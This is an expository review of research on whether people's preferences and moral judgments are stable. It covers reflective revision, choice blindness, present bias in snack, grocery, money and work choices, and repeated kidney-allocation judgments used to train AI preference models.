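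People then labelled 50 scenes, and Blair and colleagues used some of these to test the system. It scored 68% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A version with the same kind of examples and comments, but no reflective dialogue, scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and the two versions scored 65% and 53%. A small neural network that learned from 30 of a person's own labels did better on the car dilemmas, scoring 79%, although the dialogue system needed only six examples.

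Another difficulty with the comparison is that some of the dialogue system's advantage may come from predicting views it had helped to form. People labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, and five of those in the farm study had rethought their idea of respect when the system suggested alternatives. If a suggestion changed someone's standard, the dialogue system had a record of the change and the simpler version did not. Blair and colleagues want to help people construct preferences, so they need not see this as a fault. But they did not ask people again a week later, so nobody knows how many would have stood by what they said.

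### Revising to look consistent

People who notice that two of their answers conflict may change one out of embarrassment. To guard against this, Benjamin and colleagues told students before the choices began about a fictional game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Just over half said they could imagine feeling that way. The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed, and students changed only 1.9% of them.

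Inviting people to revise their judgments is therefore not enough to make them do so. Embarrassment could still play a part, because someone anxious to look consistent would also leave a matching pair of judgments alone.

The pattern of revisions is better evidence that students were not just trying to look consistent. A wish to look consistent is a reason to change one of two conflicting answers, but not a reason to change one rather than the other. If students had picked one at random, they could easily have created new conflicts with their other answers, and the total number of conflicts would not have been expected to fall, but it fell by almost two-thirds. Conflicts also remained about as common as before over the principle that a choice should not depend on whether the person turned down a safe option earlier. They went from 13.9% of the possible number to 14.2%, though a wish to look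 consistent would presumably have reduced them too.

Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) found that second thoughts can correct a bias that nobody has pointed out. They studied decoys, options that make one alternative look good because they are clearly worse than it. People's fast first choices favoured that alternative. Given more time, people revised their choices, and the decoy's effect shrank to nothing in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It stayed large only when the main options were equally valuable.

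The online results in the table are less encouraging, because people were as likely to change their gambles to fit the opposite of the independence axiom as to fit the axiom itself. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-examined the laboratory data one rule at a time. People clearly favoured the sensible rule over its opposite for only two of the six. One was transitivity. The other was the rule that removing an option someone did not choose should not change their choice, and a new experiment with 451 people confirmed that result, though with smaller effects.

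Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules. Whatever the reason, a revision that follows the independence axiom is weak evidence that the person endorses that axiom, which is close to the one Savage changed his mind to obey.

A defender of the view might reply that people can endorse consistency for its own sake. That seems right, but a person who wanted only consistency could have kept either answer, so the revision would not show which one they valued.

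### Inventing reasons

People may also sincerely endorse a choice they never made. In the first choice blindness experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to explain some of their choices between faces, including three where the experimenter had swapped in the face they rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, sometimes mentioning details that only that face had, such as earrings. These explanations were about as confident and specific as their explanations of real choices.

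If an app told Ana that her first score for the advice about her job was 40, when it was 70, she might explain the 40 as fluently as she would have explained the 70.

In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021) model how a wish to justify past choices could shape what people want next. A person puts some weight, γ (gamma), on having acted well according to some plausible set of preferences, and can adopt whichever set makes their past choices look best. They put the remaining weight on what they would actually get.

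Suppose Mia has paid $100 for an evening course that turns out to be dull. Attending would be $20 worse for her than staying at home, so she would really lose $120 by attending and $100 by staying at home. If she stays at home, she has to admit that she wasted $100, but if she attends and comes to believe that the course is worth more than it cost, she has nothing to regret. Attending then scores −120 × (1 − γ) and staying at home scores −100, so she will attend if γ is more than one-sixth. If someone asks, she will say that she values the course.

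People do not always defend their past judgments in this way. In the experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, "I made a mistake when I first chose" was the most common reason people gave for a revision. Showing people two of their own conflicting answers also makes it harder for them to defend both. A researcher could hide which answer came first, to give people less reason to side with the original.

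Another reply is that people can endorse a choice without knowing why they made it. Someone might forget why they liked a face, invent a reason, and find on reflection that it is a good one. This is a fair defence of acting on what people now endorse. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know which of two old ratings was considered when the person gave it, because people may be able to produce a reason for either.

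Asking people for reasons before they choose has mixed effects. Benjamin and colleagues review two papers in which people wrote down their reasons before making risky choices, including a choice between programmes described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Writing removed the effect of the wording in one experiment and reduced the effect of presentation in three others. But other research has found that explaining their thinking can make people worse at puzzles that need sudden insight and at decisions that depend on feelings.

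### Where reflection ends

The order in which people reconsider their answers could also determine what they end up endorsing. Suppose Mia prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Oslo, and Oslo to Lisbon. She agrees that this makes no sense and is willing to change whichever answer someone asks her about first:

- If she changes her mind about Lisbon and Rome, her ranking becomes Rome, Oslo, Lisbon.
- If she changes her mind about Rome and Oslo, it becomes Oslo, Lisbon, Rome.
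- If she changes her mind about Oslo and Lisbon, it becomes Lisbon, Rome, Oslo.

Any of the cities can come first in her ranking, and whichever ranking she reaches will be free of conflict, so nothing will prompt her to reconsider it. Rawls asked whether reflective equilibrium is unique but did not try to answer.

Benjamin and colleagues avoided this problem when a student's preferences were circular. They showed the student all the options at once and asked for a ranking, which the student could decline to give. Students agreed to rank the options 73% of the time. The researchers still presented other conflicts one pair at a time, so the order may have mattered there.

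The second session offers a partial check because it presented the questions in a new random order. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, 72.5% of initial choices and 77.7% of final choices matched across the two sessions. Reflection therefore made people's answers slightly more consistent between sessions, but more than a fifth of their final choices still differed. The new order is only one possible reason, since weeks had passed and some random error surely remained.

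If a person reaches different answers by different routes, the options may be so close in value that it hardly matters which one they pick. Where it does matter, a researcher could take them through the same conflicts in several orders and count only the conclusions they reach every time. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, this would leave some options unranked, probably including Mia's three cities. But it could settle the smoker's case, since he would presumably reject his craving whatever the order.

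## Do people turn toward temptation as the moment of choice approaches?

Suppose 100 people order a snack for next Tuesday and choose again when the trolley arrives. If temptation causes most changes, people who switch should mostly go from fruit to chocolate. If people have steady preferences and sometimes make mistakes, as many should switch to fruit as to chocolate. Either result is compatible with the views based on construction and endorsement, so this comparison mainly tests the temptation explanation against the mistake explanation.

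Mistakes should balance out even if most people prefer the same snack. Suppose 80 of the 100 prefer fruit, and everyone picks the wrong snack 10% of the time. About nine people will switch from fruit to chocolate, and about nine will switch the other way.

This works only if people are equally careful both times. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 prefer chocolate, and that people choose wrongly 30% of the time in advance, when the choice feels hypothetical, but only 10% on the day. About 23 people will then switch to chocolate and 11 to fruit, even though nobody has been tempted.

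### Why one day's answers are not enough

Many experiments on present bias question people only once. On 1 June, a researcher might ask Ana to choose between $100 that day and a larger sum on 8 June, and then between $100 on 29 June and a larger sum on 6 July. If she wants more money to wait in the first case than in the second, the researcher may infer that she will become less patient when 29 June arrives. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) explains why this does not follow. To find out, the researcher would have to ask her again on 29 June.

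The table gives the smallest later payment that Ana would accept in place of $100, in three different situations:

| Asked on | Choice | Present bias | Short of cash on 1 June | Short of cash on 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | $100 on 1 June or more on 8 June | $105 | $105 | $102 |
| 1 June | $100 on 29 June or more on 6 July | $102 | $102 | $102 |
| 29 June | $100 on 29 June or more on 6 July | $105 | $102 | $105 |

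Halevy distinguishes three conditions that her answers could meet:

- **Stationarity:** her first two answers match, so it makes no difference to her whether both payments are near or far away.
- **Time invariance:** her first and third answers match, so she answers "today or next week?" in the same way whenever someone asks.
- **Time consistency:** her second and third answers match, so she does not change her mind about the same two payments on the same two dates.

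If any two of these conditions hold, all three answers are equal, so the third holds too. If time invariance holds, then, a researcher can learn about consistency from a single day's questions. If it fails, those questions can mislead in either direction. Ana looks present-biased but never changes her mind if she is short of cash on 1 June, whereas if she is short on 29 June, she looks steady on 1 June and later changes her mind.

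### Snacks, groceries and films

In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked 200 employees to choose between fruit and junk food a week before they would eat it, and let them choose again at the time. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, give the results for four groups of 50, which add up to:

| | Took fruit on the day | Took junk food on the day |
|---|---|---|
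| Chose fruit in advance | 29 | 70 |
| Chose junk food in advance | 5 | 96 |

Random error cannot easily explain 70 switches to junk food and only 5 the other way. If mistakes were equally common in both directions, they would account for about 5 of the 70, and the other 65 would have some other cause.

Increased hunger doesn't fully explain the shift toward temptation. Among people who were not hungry on either occasion, 37 of 50 chose fruit in advance and only 15 took it on the day. But hunger can affect even a choice made a week ahead. Among those hungry both times, only 11 of 50 chose fruit in advance, and 4 took it on the day.

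A one-sided shift can also come from learning. Read and colleagues describe a study in which many women who had decided against anaesthesia before giving birth changed their minds once labour became painful. Nearly all who changed their minds were first-time mothers, while women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans. This suggests that the first-time mothers had underestimated the pain, so their later choice was probably better informed.

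*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) studied a more ordinary decision, which groceries to choose. The researchers ran a free grocery delivery programme for 389 shoppers in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, without telling them that it was an experiment. A week before delivery, shoppers chose $10 worth of food from ten kinds of fruit and vegetables and ten sweet or salty snacks. When the food arrived, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items.

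A total of 177 shoppers (46%) made an exchange on at least one such occasion, changing 203 of 474 orders. In 91 of these orders, they only swapped like for like, such as one fruit for another, which is hard to attribute to temptation. In the other 112, they changed the balance between the two kinds of food, and 96 of those changes reduced the share of fruit and vegetables.

Careless swapping would also have reduced the amount of fruit and vegetables more often than not, because the average order contained about six fruit or vegetable items and four snacks. If someone with such an order randomly swapped one item for one of the ten foods they had left out, and this changed the balance, they would lose a fruit or vegetable 69% of the time. The actual figure was 86%. Sadoff and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for random choices, and rejected the hypothesis that preferences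 had stayed the same.

The same pattern appeared in Chicago and Los Angeles. Spoiled fruit might explain the Chicago results, because all the fruit and vegetables there were perishable and none of the snacks were, but in Los Angeles most items of both kinds were perishable. The shift was small, with an average loss of about a fifth of one item across all orders, including those that nobody changed.

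In 2009 Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman studied four months of records from an online DVD rental company. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, for longer than films they wanted to watch, such as action films. They were also somewhat more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the worthy one first. This fits the idea that people put off worthy films once both kinds are in the house, but the customers may also have been waiting for an evening when they felt less tired.

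Read and colleagues describe another film experiment that complicates the idea that choosing in advance reveals a person's better judgment. People prompted to think about learning tended to choose a dry, informative film for the distant future and a funny one for immediate viewing. Those prompted to think about getting into a good mood were more likely to choose the funny film for the future than for the present. People seem to have given more weight to whichever goal the researchers had suggested when they were choosing for the distant future. If so, an advance choice can depend on what someone has just been thinking about.

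### Money

In 1983 Ainslie and Haendel gave 23 patients in a substance abuse programme a choice between some money on Friday and 25% more the following Monday. On Friday the patients could change their minds, and most of the changes were towards taking the money at once. Sayman and Öncüler used almost the same design with 38 business students in 2009 and found the opposite.

Read and colleagues suggest that both results may reflect social pressure, because the participants in each study saw one another every day and could discuss the offer. Patients may have encouraged each other to have money for the weekend, and business students may have encouraged each other to take the better return. Ainslie and Haendel's patients may also have learned that their first choice was not binding, and so given it less thought.

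To avoid these problems, Read and colleagues ran two experiments by email, so that each person chose alone. In the first, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between pairs of payments such as £20 within a day and £21 a week later. On the first Tuesday, 47% took the smaller payment when it was due at once, compared with 38% or 39% when it was one to three weeks away. By the usual one-day test, the group looked present-biased. But when those smaller payments became due over the next three weeks, 41%, 37% and 39% took them, almost the same as before.

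In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate and a $21 certificate two weeks later. They chose three weeks ahead and again when the $20 was available within the hour. Across the two experiments, the number of switches toward the sooner reward almost exactly equaled the number toward the later one.

Halevy's participants were economics students in Canada, 117 in his main experiment and 59 in a second. They made choices like Ana's, with later payments of up to $110. The numbers of switches in the four studies were:

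| Study | Towards the earlier payment | Towards the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, both experiments | 63 | 62 |
| Halevy, both experiments | 59 | 36 |

Halevy notes that the share moving towards the earlier payment was not clearly different from half in either of his experiments. Across both experiments, though, the split was 59 to 36 towards the earlier payment, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 40. There may have been a modest pull towards immediate money.

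The students who became less patient were not necessarily giving in to temptation. In the main experiment, 18 of these 37 students had at some point refused every later payment on offer in favour of $100 that day, and Halevy thinks that such students may simply have needed cash. Only 3 of the 117 students showed the complete pattern in the "present bias" column of Ana's table. Of the 61 students who changed their minds, 25 had met the stationarity condition, so the usual one-day test would have missed them.

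Some people also explained their switches by changes in their circumstances. In the gift certificate experiment, one person switched to the immediate $20 after giving notice at work and feeling short of money. Another switched after remembering that her husband's birthday was coming up. A researcher who saw only the choices could mistake the second person's switch for impulse, although she had a good reason that she had overlooked three weeks earlier.

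*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) found more evidence of this in rural Nigeria. The researchers asked 240 people to divide a gift between an earlier and a later date, and tested all three of Halevy's conditions. About 43% changed their minds about the same two dates, but only 24% also failed the one-day test. In nearly half of that smaller group, one test pointed towards impatience and the other towards patience. People who changed their minds but passed the one-day test had less access to informal credit than others and had lost more wealth in the meantime.

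### Why food and work may differ from money

Theories of temptation are about enjoying something now, but people can receive money at one time and enjoy what it buys at another. Someone who takes $20 on Tuesday may spend it in August, while someone with a credit card can go out to dinner on Tuesday and still wait for the $21. If people can borrow and save easily, we may learn what interest rates they face from their choices, but little about their self-control. This applies less in rural Nigeria, where borrowing is harder, but there a shortage of cash can look like temptation.

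Unpleasant work is harder to move around. For *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had people at Berkeley copy out blurry Greek letters and play parts of Tetris games over several weeks. Each task took just under a minute. Participants divided up to 50 tasks of each kind between two dates a week apart, at various exchange rates. At one rate, for example, doing one task sooner saved them one and a half later. They decided a week before the first date and again on that date, and either decision could count. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, so putting off work did not delay their pay.

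The researchers analysed the choices of 80 people. On average, they assigned themselves about 9% more work for the first date when it was a week away than when it arrived. Most of them also divided $20 between two dates. They gave only 47 cents more to the earlier date once it arrived, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Halevy questions the comparison because participants made their advance decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed along with the timing. A replication removed another difference between the work and money experiments, but he points out that it found a clear shift in work only at high exchange rates.

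More recent work gives other reasons for caution about the size and cause of the effect. Reddinger (2025) compared decisions about work made two days ahead with decisions made just before it began, and found far greater present bias when the consequences of the choice were certain. Experiments that carry out only one randomly chosen decision may therefore understate present bias. Gibson found that present bias could not be the only cause of inconsistency in an effort experiment, and that the results were consistent with people being too optimistic.

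People also change their minds about unpleasant tasks when temptation cannot be the reason. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, told people that they would have to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise that day, two weeks later or four weeks later. An impatient person, present-biased or not, should want to delay the noise as long as possible, and should still want to two weeks later. Yet 107 of 161 people preferred to get it over with immediately, and changes of mind were common among those who had not yet heard the noise. The researchers think people's uncertainty about how they would feel was probably important.

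The smell and sight of food may tempt people more than how soon they can have it. Read and colleagues discuss the economist George Loewenstein's theory that the smell of frying bacon creates a desire for bacon, even if the bacon will take longer to arrive than the fruit. Most experiments cannot separate the effect of smell and sight from the effect of timing, because food that people can have at once is usually in front of them. If Loewenstein is right, someone who orders next week's lunch while standing beside a frying pan is choosing in advance but still under temptation. His theory might also explain why people did not find immediate gift certificates more tempting, since gift certificates have no smell.

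Food choices do not always shift toward temptation, however. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024), 73 students chose lunches from the full menu of a Bavarian college canteen, both for the same day and for a week later. The students ate their lunch at the end of each session, whereas most of the groceries in the American experiment were eaten over several days. The researchers found no overall shift in how healthy the meals were. When choosing for the same day, students picked less healthy main dishes but healthier desserts, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

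An experiment that offers only one snack gives people no chance to compensate in this way. A student who swaps salad for a burger may also swap cake for fruit, but she may look impulsive if the record includes only the main course. The students' inconsistencies over food were also unrelated to their inconsistencies over money, so how someone handles payments may be a poor guide to which of their lunch choices to trust.

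### Testing rival explanations in Malawi

In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) tested several explanations for changed plans at once among married couples who grew tobacco in Malawi. Participants divided about a month's wages between two dates, 61 and 91 days away, by placing 20 beans in two dishes. Between 2 and 16 days before the first payment, the researchers unexpectedly visited 661 of them, showed them their original division and let them change it.

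Nearly two-thirds (432) changed their allocation. Of these, 52% moved money to the earlier date and 48% to the later one. This near-even split looks like random error, and people may have taken the visit itself as a hint that some change was appropriate. But moves to the earlier date tended to be larger, and Giné and colleagues found two signs that self-control played a part.

The researchers chose the timing of the visits at random. People whose visit was scheduled six days or less before the first payment moved about 125 kwacha more towards that payment than people with earlier visits, roughly the value of one bean. This is the study's strongest evidence of temptation, because there is no obvious reason for random mistakes to depend on how soon the payment was due. If anything, the design may understate the effect, since nobody could get the money on the day of the visit.

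The other sign was that people who had looked present-biased in the original interview later moved more money to the earlier date. Random answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who places beans at random might happen to put 12 of her 20 beans on the earlier date when it is tomorrow, but only 4 when it is two months away, so she looks present-biased. If she places the beans at random again at the revisit, she will on average put 10 on the earlier date. She will seem to have given in to temptation, but only because her original 4 was unusually low. To avoid this problem, Giné and colleagues measured each person's present bias without using the decision that the person could later revise.

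The relationship held only for people whose answers could not easily be explained by seasonal changes in how much they needed money. This restriction is reasonable in a farming area, where people may need more food during heavy work or before a harvest.

The researchers also tested three other explanations:

- **Spouses:** people did not move much more money to the earlier date when their husband or wife had favoured it. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect.
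- **Shocks:** deaths in the family and lower income than expected had no clear effect. But few families had suffered a death and most income shocks were small, so the study could have missed one.
- **Mistakes:** people with weaker financial skills were not clearly more likely to move money to the earlier date, but this estimate was also imprecise.

So an even split between the directions of change does not rule out temptation. Temptation may affect only some people, or only the last few days before the choice, while other causes produce most of the changes.

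### Who asks to be held to an advance choice

If people know they will give in to temptation, they should want to prevent themselves from changing their minds. After the first grocery delivery, Sadoff and colleagues let shoppers give up the chance to make exchanges in a later one, and 53% did so at least once. But shoppers who had changed an earlier order were less likely to make this commitment (44%) than those who had not (60%).

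The researchers suggest that people with the most serious self-control problems are the least aware of them. That may be right, but these shoppers had recently made an exchange, so they had some reason to expect another. Some may have liked the result and wanted to be able to exchange again. Refusing to commit is consistent with both explanations.

The researchers estimated that the offer would have increased the amount of fruit and vegetables by only about 1%, because most of the people who accepted it had already been keeping to their orders.

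In their work experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let people choose whether their advance decision or their later one would have a 90% chance of counting. When it cost nothing, 59% favoured the advance decision, mainly people who had put off work before, but they were not willing to pay much for it. In the canteen, by contrast, Danzer and Zeidler found that students who committed had already been balancing their meals, while those who declined showed present bias within individual types of dish.

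Some people will even pay to be able to change their choice later. In Casari and Dragone's experiment, 44 of 114 people sought the right to revise their ranking of dates for hearing the noise. A refusal to commit is therefore weak evidence of which choice a person would stand by.

### Using the items people never switched

When a person's advance choice conflicts with their immediate one, a researcher can consult that person's other choices. Sadoff and colleagues consulted the foods that shoppers never exchanged.

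Suppose Ana orders apples and carrots, then swaps the carrots for crisps at the door. Her choice between carrots and crisps changed, but she chose apples over doughnuts both times. That suggests she values fruit and vegetables, so the method would probably count the swap as a loss. If she had chosen doughnuts over apples both times, it would probably count the same swap as a gain.

The researchers estimated how much each shopper valued four features of food: being a fruit or vegetable, and the amounts of fat, carbohydrate and protein. They used only the foods the shopper had chosen both times or left out both times. They used these values to score all the foods, including the exchanged ones. This goes further than Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which would leave Ana's carrots and crisps unranked.

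By this measure, shoppers were worse off after their exchanges in 102 of the 203 orders they changed, or about half. The researchers also estimated values from the advance choices alone and from the immediate choices alone. The two sets of estimates disagreed about whether the shopper had gained or lost in 68 orders. The unswitched foods supported the advance choice in 34 of these and the immediate choice in the other 34. If the measure is right, always trusting the advance choice would have been wrong in about half of these disputed cases.

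There are reasons to doubt the measure. It estimates four values from at most 20 foods per order, and it leaves out much of what people care about, such as whether the items go together. More importantly, like an average of ratings, it would count a steady habit as a sign of what is good for someone, even if they disliked the habit.

The result does make a general policy of enforcing advance choices less attractive. Sadoff and colleagues estimated that such a policy would make about 15% of people worse off judged by their advance preferences, and about 30% judged by their immediate ones. If the policy applied only to people whose unswitched foods suggested that exchanges harmed them, these figures would fall to 0.2% and 7%.

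### What would settle the point

A better experiment would separate the passing of time from the presence of temptation. Participants could order a snack a week ahead, and the researcher could then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would choose again two days later, with the snack still five days away. The second would choose again from a written list on the day the snack arrives. The third would choose again that same day, with the food in front of them.

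The first group would show how often people change their minds when there is little to tempt them. If the other two groups turned to chocolate much more often, immediacy would be the likely cause. If only the third did, the sight and smell of the food would be a better explanation. If all three groups switched equally often in both directions, that would suggest random error. A week later, the researcher could show everyone both their choices and ask which they stood by and why. Without that step, even a large shift to chocolate would not show whether people had given in to an impulse or corrected a bad forecast.

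Researchers would have to repeat the same experiment many times to learn much about one person. In Los Angeles, 85 shoppers had two surprise chances to make exchanges. Of those who made one the first time, 82% made one the second time, as did 57% of those who had not. Whether a shopper made an exchange the first time was therefore a weak guide to what they would do next.

If Ben ordered on 20 Tuesdays and changed his mind on eight of them, the directions of those changes would be more informative. If mistakes were equally likely in each direction, all eight changes would go towards chocolate only once in 256 times, while a five-to-three split would be common.

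## When moral judgments change, is it a change of mind or noise?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong use two examples to explain why moral judgments seem to need more stability than tastes do. Nobody minds if a friend orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but if the same friend calls capital punishment wrong on Monday and acceptable on Thursday, people will want to know what happened in between. If moral judgments rest on lasting values, a person who learns nothing new should judge the same case the same way both times.

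People's general moral attitudes do have some of this steadiness. Luttrell and Togans (2020) ran five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics. In one, 454 students rated alcohol twice, about two months apart. Among students who saw their attitude as based more on morality, a one-point difference in the first rating went with a 0.83-point difference in the second. Among those who saw it as based less on morality, it went with a 0.67-point difference. Across all the studies, attitudes that people saw as based on morality were more stable, though the size of the effect varied by topic.

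A general attitude is easier to keep steady than a verdict on a hard case, where two of a person's moral concerns may conflict.

### The same dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people six sacrificial dilemmas. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a bystander can redirect it into a room with one. People rated what the bystander should do on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. A week later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories less recognisable.

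The 288 people in the analysis changed 49% of their ratings, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, switching between approval and disapproval. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points, and 54% of people made at least one. Psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma to classify someone as utilitarian or not, and about one person in seven would get a different label a week later.

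The researchers tested three explanations. The evidence went against one of them, that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually difficult, because the correlation between the two rounds, 0.66, was ordinary for tests of moral judgment. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared such dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found all three about equally stable.

Greater confidence the second time could not explain a reversal, because it would move people towards the end of the scale they already favoured. Among the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, only 45% went towards the extreme.

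The remaining explanation was that people had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Such changes should usually last, so the researchers brought 241 people back for a third round. The odds of someone reversing a judgment in that round were about five times as high if they had already reversed it between the first two. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would change their judgments.

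The researchers also asked people directly whether they had changed their minds. About 16% said they had done so on at least one dilemma after thought or discussion. These people made about 17% of the rating changes between the first two rounds, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Either people are poor judges of when they have changed their minds, or for most of those who did, the change had little effect on their ratings.

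This is good evidence that reasons did not cause most of the changes. It is weaker evidence about any single change, because someone working through a dilemma might change their answer twice and have a reason each time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test whether mood, tiredness or surroundings caused the changes.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Hospitals have to choose between patients who need the same kidney. Some AI researchers want to train systems on people's judgments about such cases, usually collected in one sitting. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether one sitting is enough.

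The researchers asked people to choose between two imaginary patients at a time, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six pairs appeared in every session with the patients and features in a new order. The researchers analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another.

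When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals departed from their own usual answer about 1% of the time. On controversial pairs, the researchers report that people did so 10 to 18% of the time, though the averages they list for the four controversial pairs range from about 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Haste does not seem to explain why people's answers changed. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1. Misclicks are also unlikely to explain much, because each choice brought up a confirmation window and people went back less than 2% of the time.

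Close calls better explain why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient in a pair. People changed their answers more often when the two scores were closer.

People's moral judgments would sometimes change even if their values did not. Suppose Mia's values give two patients scores of 10 and 4, and she misjudges each score by up to two points. She will always choose the first patient. If the scores are 10 and 9, the same errors will often reverse her choice. She may also be indifferent between two patients, in which case her answers can vary while her values stay the same.

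### Two ways to measure stability

*Moral Change or Noise?* describes a larger study of the same question by mostly the same team. The study had 1,410 participants, who took part in up to five sessions a couple of days apart. The researchers analysed answers from the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, who now differed in up to eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the easiest two, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest two, four favoured each patient.

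The researchers measured consistency on these six pairs as follows:

response stability = times the person gave their usual answer / times they saw the pair

If Mia sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times, her response stability is 0.8 and her response instability is 20%. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, when she chooses each patient equally often.

This measure ignores the order of her answers. She would score 0.8 if she chose A eight times and then B twice, which looks like a change of mind, but also if her two choices of B came at random points. If she chose A five times and then B five times, she would score 0.5, as if she had no view, even though she may have changed her mind once and kept to it.

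The average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs, and was higher when more features conflicted. An instability of 20% is substantial, because even someone who saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would average only about 34%. One patient would usually come out ahead by luck. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 14% of judgments that reversed in the sacrificial dilemmas, because that figure came from comparing two answers. If Mia's stability is 0.8, her instability is 20%, but two of her answers picked at random from a long series will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

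The other measure uses all 60 answers in a session. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each session's choices, which amounts to an estimate of the rule the person was following. They then applied the rules from two sessions to 10,000 new pairs of patients and counted how often they picked the same one:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

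If two of Mia's rules agree on 85% of pairs, and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7.

Some disagreement between fitted rules is inevitable, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by simulating people who followed one fixed rule perfectly. Rules fitted to different simulated sessions agreed 88 to 89% of the time, compared with 80 to 81% for real people, so more than half the disagreement between a real person's sessions could come from the fitting. *Moral Change or Noise?* gives no such baseline, so the model instability it reports is hard to interpret.

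The paper reports that model stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Problems with fitting the model should be about as bad after two days as after eight, so the decline points to some real drift in how people chose, though their values may not have changed.

### Four groups of participants

The researchers divided people at the midpoint of each measure, which produced four groups:

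| Repeated answers | Fitted rules | People | How their rules developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started fairly simple and became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started more complex and became simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Stayed complex, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Stayed complex, with shifting weights |

Here, a simple rule is one that depends mostly on one or two features. The labels are relative, because splitting people at the midpoint of each measure labels about half of them "unstable" however steady they all are.

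The researchers argue that instability is more than random noise because it was related to how hard people found a pair, how many features they used and how long they took. But random error also reverses close calls most often, as Mia's scores show, so the relationship with difficulty doesn't count against noise. The difficulty measure is also flawed, because the model gives smaller weights to someone who answers erratically, which makes all of that person's pairs look like close calls. Boerstler and colleagues had avoided this by putting everyone's weights on the same scale, and still found that people were less stable on close calls, so the relationship is probably real.

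The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. These networks made about 16 more errors per 100 choices for the least stable group than for the most stable one. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together had a smaller gap, about 5 errors per 100, but only because it predicted the stable people less accurately than the small networks did.

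As with film ratings, random error limits how accurately any system can predict people's answers, so a higher error rate does not show that a system has misunderstood someone's values.

The change in errors over time is more informative. For the least stable group, networks trained on one session generally predicted answers less accurately the more questions people had answered since that session. The increase in errors was small, at most about four percentage points over the later sessions for networks trained on the first. Random error at a constant rate would not cause an increase. A change in values would, but so would growing carelessness, because more random answers are harder to predict.

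### Tired or settled?

The two groups with stable answers pose the opposite puzzle, because their rules became simpler. Suppose in her first session Mia weighs how many years of life a patient would gain, how many dependents they have, how long they have been on the waiting list and how much they drink. By the fifth, she decides almost entirely by years of life gained.

She may be tired after judging nearly 300 pairs of patients, and looking at one feature is less work than looking at eight. If so, a hospital that wanted her considered view should use her early answers. Or she may have started without a clear view and discovered, by working through cases, that years of life matter most to her, which would make her later answers the considered ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes both possibilities and concludes that choices alone cannot decide between them, because they contain no information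 about why a person changed.

Her consistency would not show that her preferences were considered, either. A tired person who looks at only one feature will give very steady answers, since a one-feature rule is easy to apply. A person's answers could therefore become more stable because she was thinking less.

People who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The groups with stable answers showed the largest mismatch between these ratings and the features their choices seemed to depend on, probably because they named more features than they used. They may have believed the other features mattered but stopped checking them out of fatigue, or they may have wanted to sound thorough. There was no clear difference between the groups in two other comparisons, which used people's rankings of the features and their descriptions of their strategy.

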